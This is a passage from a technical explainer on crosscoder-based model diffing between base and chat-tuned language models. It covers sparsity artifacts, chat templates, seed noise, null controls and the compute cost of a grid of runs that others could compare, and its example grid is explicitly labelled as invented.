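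Layer 23 of Dream is at about the same relative depth as the layer where Chopra found the largest changes. The two results can both be right, because Wang and colleagues measured how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions overall, which it can do even if tuning changes which latents are active on a given token. Good transfer at the middle layers also doesn't rule out new features there. Gemma's 134 chat-only latents are 0.18% of its dictionary, so leaving them out might hardly affect the average loss.

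Wu and colleagues also found that base and chat models have much in common at middle layers. They averaged a model's activations over a few requests for each tool, then used these averages to identify which tool a new request needed. Averages from a base model kept most of their accuracy on its chat version, and vice versa.

Their steering experiments give a reason not to simply move the crosscoder to the last layer. In Gemma 3 4B, adding the difference between two tools' averages at layer 20 changed the model's choice in 92 of 210 cases. Removing the part of that direction that raises the score of the tool's name left the number almost the same, at 93. At the last layer, the same removal cut the number from 119 to 0. Chat-only latents near the output might therefore mostly represent the next word, while those at middle layers represent the decision behind it. If so, a higher count at the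 last layer wouldn't necessarily mean more new concepts.

### Per-layer counts from separate dictionaries

Wu and colleagues publish latent counts at several depths for base and chat models, but they count latents active for exactly one of 15 tools rather than new features. They used public autoencoders with about 16,000 latents.

| Gemma 3 model | About 25% depth | 50% | 65% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
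| 1B base | 3 | 11 | 19 | 43 |
| 1B chat | 3 | 36 | 125 | 81 |
| 4B base | no count | 49 | 73 | no count |
| 4B chat | 3 | 50 | 36 | 80 |
| 12B base | 10 | 28 | 62 | 78 |
| 12B chat | 3 | 31 | 56 | 78 |
| 27B base | 12 | 62 | 72 | 79 |
| 27B chat | 4 | 45 | 60 | 75 |

Every count in the table comes from a different autoencoder, and Wu and colleagues warn that such counts aren't directly comparable. Subtracting the base row from the chat row therefore doesn't reliably show how many tool latents chat tuning added or removed. At 65% depth, the chat count is 106 higher than the base count for the 1B model and 37 lower for the 4B model. At half depth, it is 25 higher for the 1B model and one higher for the 4B model.

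A crosscoder avoids part of this problem because it uses one dictionary for both models. But each layer needs its own crosscoder, so a difference between layers 13 and 20 could come from how well the two crosscoders were trained. The crosscoders should at least have the same width and reconstruct their activations about equally well, and each should be trained with several seeds. Matching L0 may not be enough if deeper layers need more active latents.

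### What differed between the Gemma and Llama runs

Changing the model pair usually means changing the crosscoder's settings too. The table shows the differences in Minder's runs.

| Setting or result | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 73,728 | not stated | not stated |
| L0 of the L1 crosscoder | 101 | 110 | 201 |
| $k$ for BatchTopK | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Starting decoder norm for BatchTopK | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
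| Schedule for $k$ | constant | constant | 1,000 down to 200 over 5,000 steps |
| Template tokens | Gemma's own | several replaced | several replaced |
| Variance explained by L1 | 84.4% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Variance explained by BatchTopK | 87.6% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

Minder and colleagues found the smaller starting norm crucial for the 8B crosscoder to converge. They replaced template tokens because Llama's embeddings (its input vectors for tokens) are very different for some of them. The marker that opens a role label became two line breaks, and the markers that close a label or end a turn became "####".

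The replacement could easily affect the count. Chat-only latents in Gemma often depend on template tokens. Llama's base model was trained on ordinary web text containing line breaks and "####", so the base and chat models may differ less at those positions than they would with the original markers. If Gemma lost the 40% of its chat-only latents that are active mainly on template tokens, it would have about 80 left, fewer than the 97 in Llama 3.1 8B. In practice, some of those latents would probably activate on the replacement tokens instead.

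The Llama BatchTopK crosscoders also reconstruct less accurately than Gemma's, leaving 18.5% of the variance unexplained compared with 12.4%. The count misses any chat features in that unexplained variance.

### Which comparisons between pairs survive

Whether Gemma has more new latents than Llama 3.1 8B depends on the test for newness. Gemma has more chat-only latents under both sparsity rules. But Llama has more L1 latents left after removing those that fail the lenient Latent Scaling test (1,232 to 1,044). It also has more BatchTopK latents with a scaling ratio below 0.2 (382 to 301). Ranking Gemma above Llama is therefore unreliable even before considering the differences in training.

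Llama 3.1 8B exceeds Llama 3.2 1B on all of these counts, which is consistent with larger models gaining more features from tuning. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* suggests the same for reasoning models, because latents leaned further toward the tuned model on average in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair than in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Neither comparison isolates model size. The 8B Llama crosscoders have twice the L0 and probably twice the width of the 1B ones, and if those widths are right, the 1B model has the larger L1 share. For Qwen, the higher average score could mean only that the larger tuned model has larger activations than its base model.

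The ordering of the two sparsity rules is much more robust. Besides the three chat pairs, Minder and colleagues compared two pairs in which both models had already been through some form of tuning:

- **Medical:** the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and Meditron3, a version tuned further on medical material. The crosscoders used 50 million tokens of chats and 39 million of medical text.
- **Reasoning:** a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, and an Nvidia model that trained it further with reinforcement learning. The crosscoders used 50 million tokens of chats and 50 million of mathematical reasoning.

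In these two pairs, L1 gave 246 and 59 latents exclusive to the tuned model, and BatchTopK gave none. L1 therefore had the higher count in all five pairs, which cover three model families and several kinds of tuning. If the choice between L1 and BatchTopK made no difference, the same method would have the higher count in all five pairs only one time in 16, and the gaps are far too large to look like ordinary noise. The runs all come from one team's pipeline, but the two faults in the L1 loss also give reason to expect this result.

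Medical or reasoning training may have added features despite the zero counts. In the medical pair, 13 BatchTopK latents had a scaling ratio below 0.2 and 55 were below 0.4, even though none passed the norm cutoff. In the reasoning pair, none were below 0.2 and two were below 0.4. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders also tend to miss narrow behaviors, as the *Delta-Crosscoder* experiments showed.

Chat tuning appears to have changed Gemma more than the later medical training did. After removing false latents, the L1 counts are 1,044 for chat tuning and 11 for medical training, and the BatchTopK counts below a ratio of 0.2 are 301 and 13. Comparing these two pairs seems reasonable because they share an architecture and have similar L0 values, so fewer things differ than between Gemma and Llama. The training texts differ, but probably not enough to reverse gaps this large.

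### Equal and unequal numbers of exclusive latents

In Anthropic's Claude-like models, the two models compared had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, while in most of the Gemma dictionaries chat-only latents far outnumber base-only ones. An equal split could arise if tuning modifies existing features, so it doesn't necessarily show that tuning removes as many features as it adds.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues favor an explanation of this second kind. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and tuning might tie that feature more closely to what the user asked. The old and new versions would be active in slightly different contexts, so the crosscoder could give each model its own latent. The latents they could interpret fit this account, since those exclusive to the base model and those exclusive to the assistant were active in similar contexts,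 including chatbot conversations. The counts of exclusive latents also stayed symmetric after they gave shared features their own latents with a lower sparsity penalty.

The L1 penalty could contribute to the symmetry, because Latent Decoupling splits a shared concept into one base-only and one chat-only latent. Gemma's L1 crosscoder has 1,432 more base-only latents and 3,042 more chat-only latents than its BatchTopK crosscoder. Even if all the extra base-only latents came from such pairs, decoupling would explain only 1,432 of the extra chat-only latents. Most of the other 1,610 would have to come from faults that add more chat-only than base-only latents, such as shrinkage of base directions that were already shorter.

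Gemma's larger chat activations also raise the chat-only count relative to the base-only count. In the earlier example, where they were 20% larger, a latent counted as chat-only if its chat direction was about 4.2 times as long as its base direction after rescaling, while a base-only latent would need a base direction six times as long as its chat direction. The two counts could therefore differ even if the groups were equally large.

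*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reduces this problem by scaling each model's activations to the same median length before training. Evidence from Gemma is mixed on whether this restores symmetry. *Cross-Model Crosscoder*, which also rescales the models separately, has three chat-only and four base-only latents, too few to mean much. The older L1 dictionary from Kissane and colleagues also uses separate rescaling but still has 2.7 times as many chat-only latents as base-only ones, so unequal activation sizes can't fully explain the asymmetry.

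Counts can also be lopsided when the two models don't differ by chat tuning. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense model with a mixture of experts and found 3,226 latents exclusive to the first and 910 exclusive to the second, using looser cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.3. The scores didn't form the three clear groups seen when a crosscoder compares a model with its own fine-tuned version, so crosscoders don't always produce those groups or the same balance between them.

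### The chat template

Kissane and colleagues left Gemma's chat template out of their training text because it often breaks the base model, so their dictionary can't contain latents that depend on template tokens.

The choice affects more than a few punctuation latents. Minder and colleagues report how much of each interpretable latent's activity falls on template tokens, and the table shows some of their figures for the BatchTopK crosscoder.

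| What the latent responds to | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|
| The model has just refused a request | 96.6% |
| Requests for detailed information | 93.3% |
| Jokes | 68.3% |
| Requests to rewrite something | 58.7% |
| Requests for a summary | 49.7% |
| Requests for harmful instructions | 27.0% |
| False statements by the user | 16.0% |

Most of these latents concern the content of a message, not its format. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the markers after a user's message are the first positions where it has access to the entire request, which makes them a natural place to represent the kind of request. With plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant", the model might represent the same information on other tokens, or less distinctly.

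Template tokens may also inflate the count of new features. The base model's training does little to teach it what the markers mean, so its activations there could lack a concept that it represents elsewhere. Latent Scaling can't detect when the chat model reuses such a concept on template tokens. Minder and colleagues found that most of the latents with the lowest ratios are active mainly on these tokens.

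Two crosscoders trained on the same conversations with the same settings, one with the template and one with plain labels, would measure this effect. A latent that appears in both is better evidence of a new concept than one that appears only with the template. The template-only latent could still matter for behavior, since the released chat model's input always includes the template in normal use.

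### The mix of chats and other text

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested whether chat transcripts were responsible for their exclusive latents by training on pretraining text alone. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, so most of the total didn't depend on chats in the training text. The two sides stayed about as symmetric as before.

Chats may still matter a lot for finding real chat features. The experiment used an L1 crosscoder, and the L1 penalty can produce exclusive latents that are artifacts, whatever the training text. If two thirds of the original latents were artifacts, as in Gemma, and their number didn't change, a 20% drop in the total would mean a 60% drop among the real ones. Nobody has reported Latent Scaling results for Anthropic's crosscoders, so the actual share of artifacts is unknown.

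The proportion of chats should matter as well as their presence. In the simple model used earlier for width, a dictionary learns the most frequent features first, and frequency falls as $i^{-1.5}$ with rank $i$. Suppose some features occur only in chats, which make up a share $p$ of the text. If the lowest frequency worth a latent stays the same, the number of these features that the dictionary learns is

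$$N_{\text{chat}} \propto p^{2/3}$$

Cutting chats from half of the text to a quarter would leave 63% of these latents, and cutting them to a tenth would leave 34%. These figures are rough because the exponent is an assumption, but they show how the data mix could change the count even if the models stayed the same. Minder's chat pairs and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* both use equal amounts of web text and chats, which makes them easier to compare.

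The source of the conversations also matters. The LMSYS replies come from many chatbots, and Minder and colleagues note that they are unlike what Gemma would write. A crosscoder trained on them captures how Gemma processes other models' answers, but not much of how it writes its own. Minder and colleagues tested their crosscoders on Gemma's own replies but did not train on them. Training on such replies might reveal chat-only latents for planning or continuing a response, where the current crosscoders are weakest.

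## Running and reporting a count that others can compare

Most of the work of making a chat-only count comparable comes before training, when the researcher has to decide what the count is for, which settings to hold fixed and which to vary, and how to recognize a failed run.

### Stating the claim first

The number of crosscoders depends on the claim, and some useful claims are cheap.

| Claim | Crosscoders to train |
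|---|---|
| These latents are worth inspecting | 3: one setting, three seeds |
| One sparsity rule gives more false latents than another | 8: four seeds for each rule |
| Chat tuning added roughly this many features | 27 or more: a grid of widths, L0 values and seeds, plus controls |
| Chat tuning added more to one model than to another | 54 or more: the same grid for both pairs |

The third claim is the hardest to support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends treating features that look exclusive to one model as hypotheses that need further validation. Even a full grid only counts latents that pass a test, and passing doesn't establish that chat tuning created the concept.

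Before seeing the results, the researcher should also write down the test for newness, its cutoff and the rule for rejecting failed runs. The count for a single Gemma crosscoder can range from zero to 3,269 depending on the test, so choosing the test afterwards would let the researcher strongly influence the count.

### Settings to hold fixed

Every run should read the same saved activations. For Gemma 2 2B, the activations from both models on 200 million tokens take up about 1.8 terabytes at 16 bits per number. The report should list the datasets, the number of tokens from each, the chat template, the layer and any rescaling.

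The report should also explain how the researcher handled outliers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* leaves a vector out of the loss if it is more than twice the batch's median length. Some of Qwen's vectors, especially on the first token, were ten times the median length. Failing entirely to reconstruct one of these adds 100 times as much squared error as failing to reconstruct a typical vector, so a few of them can distort the dictionary.

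Hardware can also affect the results. Chen and colleagues first concluded that longer preference training changed their model more reliably, because 0, 2 and 4 of their four runs stood out from the noise after 12, 29 and 60 steps, respectively. But they had processed the base model and most of the tuned models on different types of graphics processor. When they repeated the analysis on one type, the numbers were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the conclusion.

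If every dictionary trains on the same number of tokens, a wide one could end up with too few chat-only latents, because wide dictionaries may need more training than narrow ones and crosscoders tend to learn exclusive concepts late. Counting these latents halfway through training and again at the end shows whether the number has settled.

### Accepting a run before counting

Some runs fail, and the decision to discard one shouldn't depend on its count. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) accepts a crosscoder only if the fraction of variance explained is above 0.75 and L0 is at most 250 for both models. But it fits the cutoffs for exclusive latents separately for each run, so counts from different runs don't measure quite the same thing.

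That acceptance rule would also accept the dictionary from *Cross-Model Crosscoder*, which explains about 87% of the variance although 43% of its latents are dead. A limit on dead latents, perhaps 10%, would exclude it. The report has to define "dead", because papers define it differently. *Delta-Crosscoder* counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, while Minder and colleagues count one as dead if it has little or no activity on their validation text.

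L0 needs to be measured even under BatchTopK, because the threshold used after training can leave a different number of latents active on chats than on web text. Runs in the same column of the grid should have nearly the same L0 on held-out text.

Explained variance is necessary but not sufficient. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data and found that one type improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. It is also useful to report how much the model's next-token loss changes when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does for checkpoints from a model's pretraining.

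### The grid, the test and the released file

A reasonable grid for Gemma combines three widths (36,864, 73,728 and 147,456) with three L0 values (50, 100 and 200), with three seeds for each combination. The middle combination matches Minder's BatchTopK crosscoder. Changing one setting at a time would need fewer runs but couldn't show whether the effect of L0 depends on width.

Every run then gets the same test. Minder's norm cutoff of 0.9 followed by the two Latent Scaling limits is a sensible default, mainly because the results can be compared with existing figures. The report should plot the count at every cutoff from 0.8 to 1, since a count at a single cutoff doesn't show how many latents fall just on either side of it.

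Better still, the researcher can release each latent's two decoder norms, three scaling ratios and activation frequency, so that anyone could redo the count under another rule. At four bytes per number, the data for all 27 crosscoders would take up about 56 megabytes.

The last step is to match latents across runs by their chat directions and report how many chat-only latents recur in all three seeds. Each width needs its own baseline match rate. Peng and colleagues matched 87% of latents between two seeds at a width of 4,096 but only 54.5% at 32,768, though the wider dictionaries also had twice the $k$.

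*Crosscoding Through Time* uses three seeds throughout and reports L0, dead latents and loss as averages over them. For a chat-only count, the individual values matter as much as the average, so the report should list all 27 values.

### Null controls

A null control runs the whole procedure on two models with no relevant difference, so every "new" latent it finds is a false positive. The simplest version compares a model with itself, as *Delta-Crosscoder* did with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Among the latents not designated as shared, one model's share of the summed norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal norms. Fujisawa and Kondo's crosscoders also had no model-specific latents when both sides received identical activations.

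These results offer little reassurance because a standard crosscoder can hardly fail this test. Minder and colleagues give the two models the same initial encoder and decoder weights. If the activations are also identical, both halves of the crosscoder receive the same updates at every step, and each latent's two norms stay equal apart from rounding. The test can catch a programming error, such as misaligned tokens, but it can't detect Complete Shrinkage, which occurs only when a concept is stronger in one model.

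A harder control multiplies one copy's activations by 1.2. The two sides still have exactly the same concepts, but now at different strengths. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length $a$ to the base side and $1.2a$ to the other. Under the squared-error L1 loss used earlier, with penalty weight $\lambda$, the fitted lengths are

$$b = \max\left(0,\ a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right), \qquad c = \max\left(0,\ 1.2a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

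The latent counts as chat-only when $c$ is above zero and $b$ is at most a fifth of $c$, which happens for $a$ between about $0.42\lambda$ and $0.53\lambda$. An L1 crosscoder should therefore produce false chat-only latents from weak concepts, while a BatchTopK crosscoder should score every latent at about 0.58 and produce none. Nobody seems to have published this control. The control works only if the code doesn't rescale each model's activations separately, since that would undo the multiplication.

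A third control compares two models fine-tuned with the same recipe that differ only in their training seed. The recipe can't explain any real differences between them, so the number of latents exclusive to one of them is a floor that a count must exceed to support a claim about the recipe. Chen and colleagues compared repeated training runs this way, using pairs of latents that are active together. They note that the approach would also work for crosscoder latents, but they didn't try it. Outside researchers studying Gemma would have to use their own recipe.

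Ranking a real count against a few null counts can't provide strong statistical evidence on its own. Even if the real count is higher than all $k$ null counts, that would happen by chance once in $k+1$ tries. Chen and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to their comparison of a base model with $k$ reruns, however large the difference. Reaching the usual 5% level takes 19 reruns, and they eventually trained 20 for one recipe.

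*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows how much a control can change the conclusions. It used sparse autoencoders to look for behaviors deliberately trained into small Gemma models, such as a special interest in military submarines. On general prompts, its main measure rose above a noise floor, set at the 95th percentile, for only one of 12 models. On prompts designed to trigger the behavior, the original model also exceeded the floor when the analysis left out the comparison between models. Without the original model as a control, the effect of the prompts could have been mistaken for an effect of training.

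The procedure also needs a positive control, because a method that never finds anything would pass every null control. One option is to take two copies of a model and add known directions to the activations of one copy, with each direction added on its own set of tokens. Varying the strength and frequency of these directions would show how small a difference the crosscoder can detect.

Artificial data allow a more complete test. *SynthSAEBench* provides a dataset with 16,384 known features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two ways to score a dictionary against these features. The first matches latents to features one to one and averages their cosine similarities. The second checks whether each latent is active on the same examples as its best-matching feature. The dataset simulates a single model, but hiding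 some features from one of two simulated models would make it a crosscoder test, similar to the smaller one in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

### A worked grid with invented numbers

The counts below are invented. They represent chat-only latents that pass Latent Scaling in 27 BatchTopK crosscoders for one model pair. Each cell lists the counts for the three seeds in the same order.

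| Width | L0 = 50 | L0 = 100 | L0 = 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | 60, 78, 69 | 92, 75, 85 | 88, 104, 93 | 83 |
| 73,728 | 96, 118, 107 | 133, 113, 126 | 141, 120, 135 | 121 |
| 147,456 | 150, 171, 162 | 188, 165, 181 | 175, 201, 188 | 176 |
| Average | 112 | 129 | 138 | |

Only the seed varies within a cell, so the spread there measures seed noise. With $n_{ws}$ for the count from seed $s$ in cell $w$ and $\bar{n}_w$ for that cell's average, the pooled standard deviation is

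$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{18}\sum_{w=1}^{9}\sum_{s=1}^{3}(n_{ws}-\bar{n}_w)^2} \approx 10.4$$

The divisor is 18 because each of the nine cells has three counts and loses one degree of freedom to its average, leaving two per cell. Each width or L0 average covers nine runs, so the difference between two width averages, or between two L0 averages, has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/9}$, or about 4.9.

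The first doubling of width raises the average by 38 latents and the second by 55. These increases are about 8 and 11 standard errors, so width clearly affects the count here. Raising L0 from 50 to 100 adds 16 latents, or 3.3 standard errors, which is probably a real effect. Raising it from 100 to 200 adds 10, about two standard errors, which could still be chance.

A researcher with one run per setting could easily have got the direction of the L0 effect wrong. At a width of 73,728, the count for the second seed falls from 118 latents at an L0 of 50 to 113 at an L0 of 100.

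The first doubling of width adds 38, 40 and 37 latents at the three L0 values. Given the seed noise, these figures are similar enough that the effect of width doesn't seem to depend on L0.

Each doubling of dictionary size multiplies the count by about 1.45, while the share of the dictionary falls from 0.22% to 0.16% and then to 0.12%. Readers would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether wider dictionaries find more, depending on whether a report gave only the count or only the share.

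Matching latents across runs helps determine whether the extra latents in a wider dictionary are new features. Suppose 51 of the 121 chat-only latents (42%) in one run at the middle width have no match in a second run at that width with a different seed, and 66 of the 176 (38%) in a run at the largest width have no match in the first run. The unmatched share is no higher between widths than between seeds, so the unmatched latents give no sign that the wider dictionary found features the narrower one missed. Splitting and ordinary seed variation could explain the increase from 121 to 176.

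Splitting seems to occur in practice. When *Delta-Crosscoder* enlarged its dictionary from 5 to 32 latents per activation entry, the one or two latents behind a trained behavior became about six related ones.

Suppose a second model pair gives 140, 118 and 129 latents at the middle width and an L0 of 100. Its average is 129, compared with 124 for the first pair. That difference of 5 is much smaller than the range of 20 across the first pair's seeds at the same settings. Someone who trained one crosscoder per pair could have reported 140 against 113, which puts the second pair 24% ahead, or 118 against 133, which puts it 11% behind. With this much noise, a researcher would need about 70 seeds per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.

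Using the whole grid is more efficient if the difference holds across settings. If the two pairs were really equal, the same pair would have the higher average in all nine cells only about once in 256 tries. But the comparison works only if both pairs use the same settings in each cell. Doubling the width changes the first pair's count by far more than 5, so either pair could have the higher count if they were measured at different widths.

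### What the grid costs

Each of Minder's crosscoders takes 10 A100 hours to train and 6 H100 hours for Latent Scaling. At those rates, the full grid of 27 crosscoders takes 270 A100 hours and 162 H100 hours for one layer and one model pair, plus 16 H100 hours to collect both models' activations. The same rates apply to Llama 3.2 1B.

The estimate assumes that training a crosscoder takes the same time at every width. If training time is proportional to width, the grid above takes about 315 A100 hours instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues put GPU time 150% to 200% higher, which comes to 675 to 810 A100 hours or 405 to 486 H100 hours. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports a similar order of magnitude for two 8B models, at about 24 H100 hours of training per crosscoder.

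| Plan for Gemma 2 2B | Crosscoders | Training, A100 hours | Latent Scaling, H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 27 | 270 | 162 |
| Without the four corner cells | 15 | 150 | 90 |
| Also without an L0 of 50 | 12 | 120 | 72 |
| Three seeds in the middle cell, one run at double width, one at double L0 | 5 | 50 | 30 |

The first cells to drop should be the corners, which combine an extreme width with an extreme L0 and mainly show whether the two effects depend on each other. In the invented grid the effects are independent, so dropping the corners would have changed little. The cells with an L0 of 50 can be dropped next, because evidence from single-model dictionaries suggests that 100 is more likely too low than too high.

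The three runs with different seeds in the middle cell are the last ones to cut, because they provide the only measure of noise, and single runs elsewhere mean very little without it. Even the smallest plan that includes them can detect a large effect. In the invented grid, a single run at double width (181, say) is more than five standard deviations above the middle cell's average of 124, but a single run at double L0 (135) is only about one standard deviation above it.

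Running Latent Scaling on 10 million tokens instead of 50 million, as Minder and colleagues did for Llama 3.1 8B, would also cut its time for the full grid from 162 hours to about 32, if time is proportional to the number of tokens. Three runs of the rescaled-copy control add 30 A100 hours but are more useful than another corner cell.

### Checking someone else's count

Readers can find most faults from a good report without retraining anything.

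| What to check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Sparsity rule | The dictionary uses an L1 penalty, many scores are almost exactly 1, and Latent Scaling rejects half of the chat-only latents or more. |
| Cutoff | A shift of 0.01 in the cutoff changes the count by a third, or the cutoff differs between runs. |
| Activation size | The main peak of the norm scores is well away from 0.5, so one model's activations are probably larger overall. |
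| Dead latents | Explained variance looks good, but a large part of the dictionary never activates. |
| Width | The paper compares raw counts or shares from dictionaries of different widths. Chen and colleagues found an apparent scaling law that disappeared once they used measures independent of width. |
| Splitting | Several chat-only latents have nearly the same description, and few latents in the wider dictionary are novel. |
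| Seeds | The report gives one number, or an average without the individual runs. |
| Chat template | Most of the new latents are active mainly on template tokens, and there is no run with plain labels for comparison. |
| Null control | There is none, or the only one compares a model with itself. |
| Comparison of model pairs | The gap between the pairs is smaller than the range across seeds within one of them. |
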